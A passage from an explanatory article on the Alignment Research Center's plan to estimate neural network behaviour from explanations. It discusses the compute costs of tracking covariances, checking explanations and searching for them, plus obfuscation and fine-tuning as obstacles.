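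The form of a description also affects how much computation is needed to use it. Carrying the full covariance matrix of the colour image through a first layer takes about as many operations as running 150,000 images through that layer. If the matrix consists of 100 shared patterns plus independent noise, the same step takes only about as many operations as running a thousand images. For cases where even this is too slow, ARC suggests that the explanation could specify which covariances the estimator should track.

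An estimator that had to check its explanation would need far more computation. Training might try many networks and keep one whose average output is unusual purely by chance. Someone who watched the training could report this but might have no short way to prove it. ARC estimates that requiring proof of such reports would multiply the estimator's running time by the network's size, which is at least 175 billion for GPT-3. ARC doesn't expect anyone to be able to run that much computation, so its main version of the principle lets the estimator accept the explanation without checking it.

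Search may be the hardest of the three computational demands to control. A list of the 1,000 strongest dependences among groups of three pixels would be short, but finding them by brute force in a million colour images would take about 10²¹ multiplications. ARC would accept a search that takes as long as training, and considers the resulting doubling of compute a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the underlying bet as a hypothesis about scaling laws for finding and explaining phenomena. Mathematicians have explained by hand thousands of phenomena that they found by hand, so gradient descent might also be able to explain what it finds. The evidence from mathematics is encouraging but limited, because none of those phenomena was nearly as complex as a large network.

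Cryptography suggests that the search can fail even when a short explanation exists. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to scramble a program so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond the program's outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to follow training from the start and record each structure as it appears.

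The cost of explaining a network depends on when the search for an explanation begins. Companies often build new systems by further training an existing base model. Matolcsi thinks this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch, which would add the cost of training to the cost of finding the explanation.
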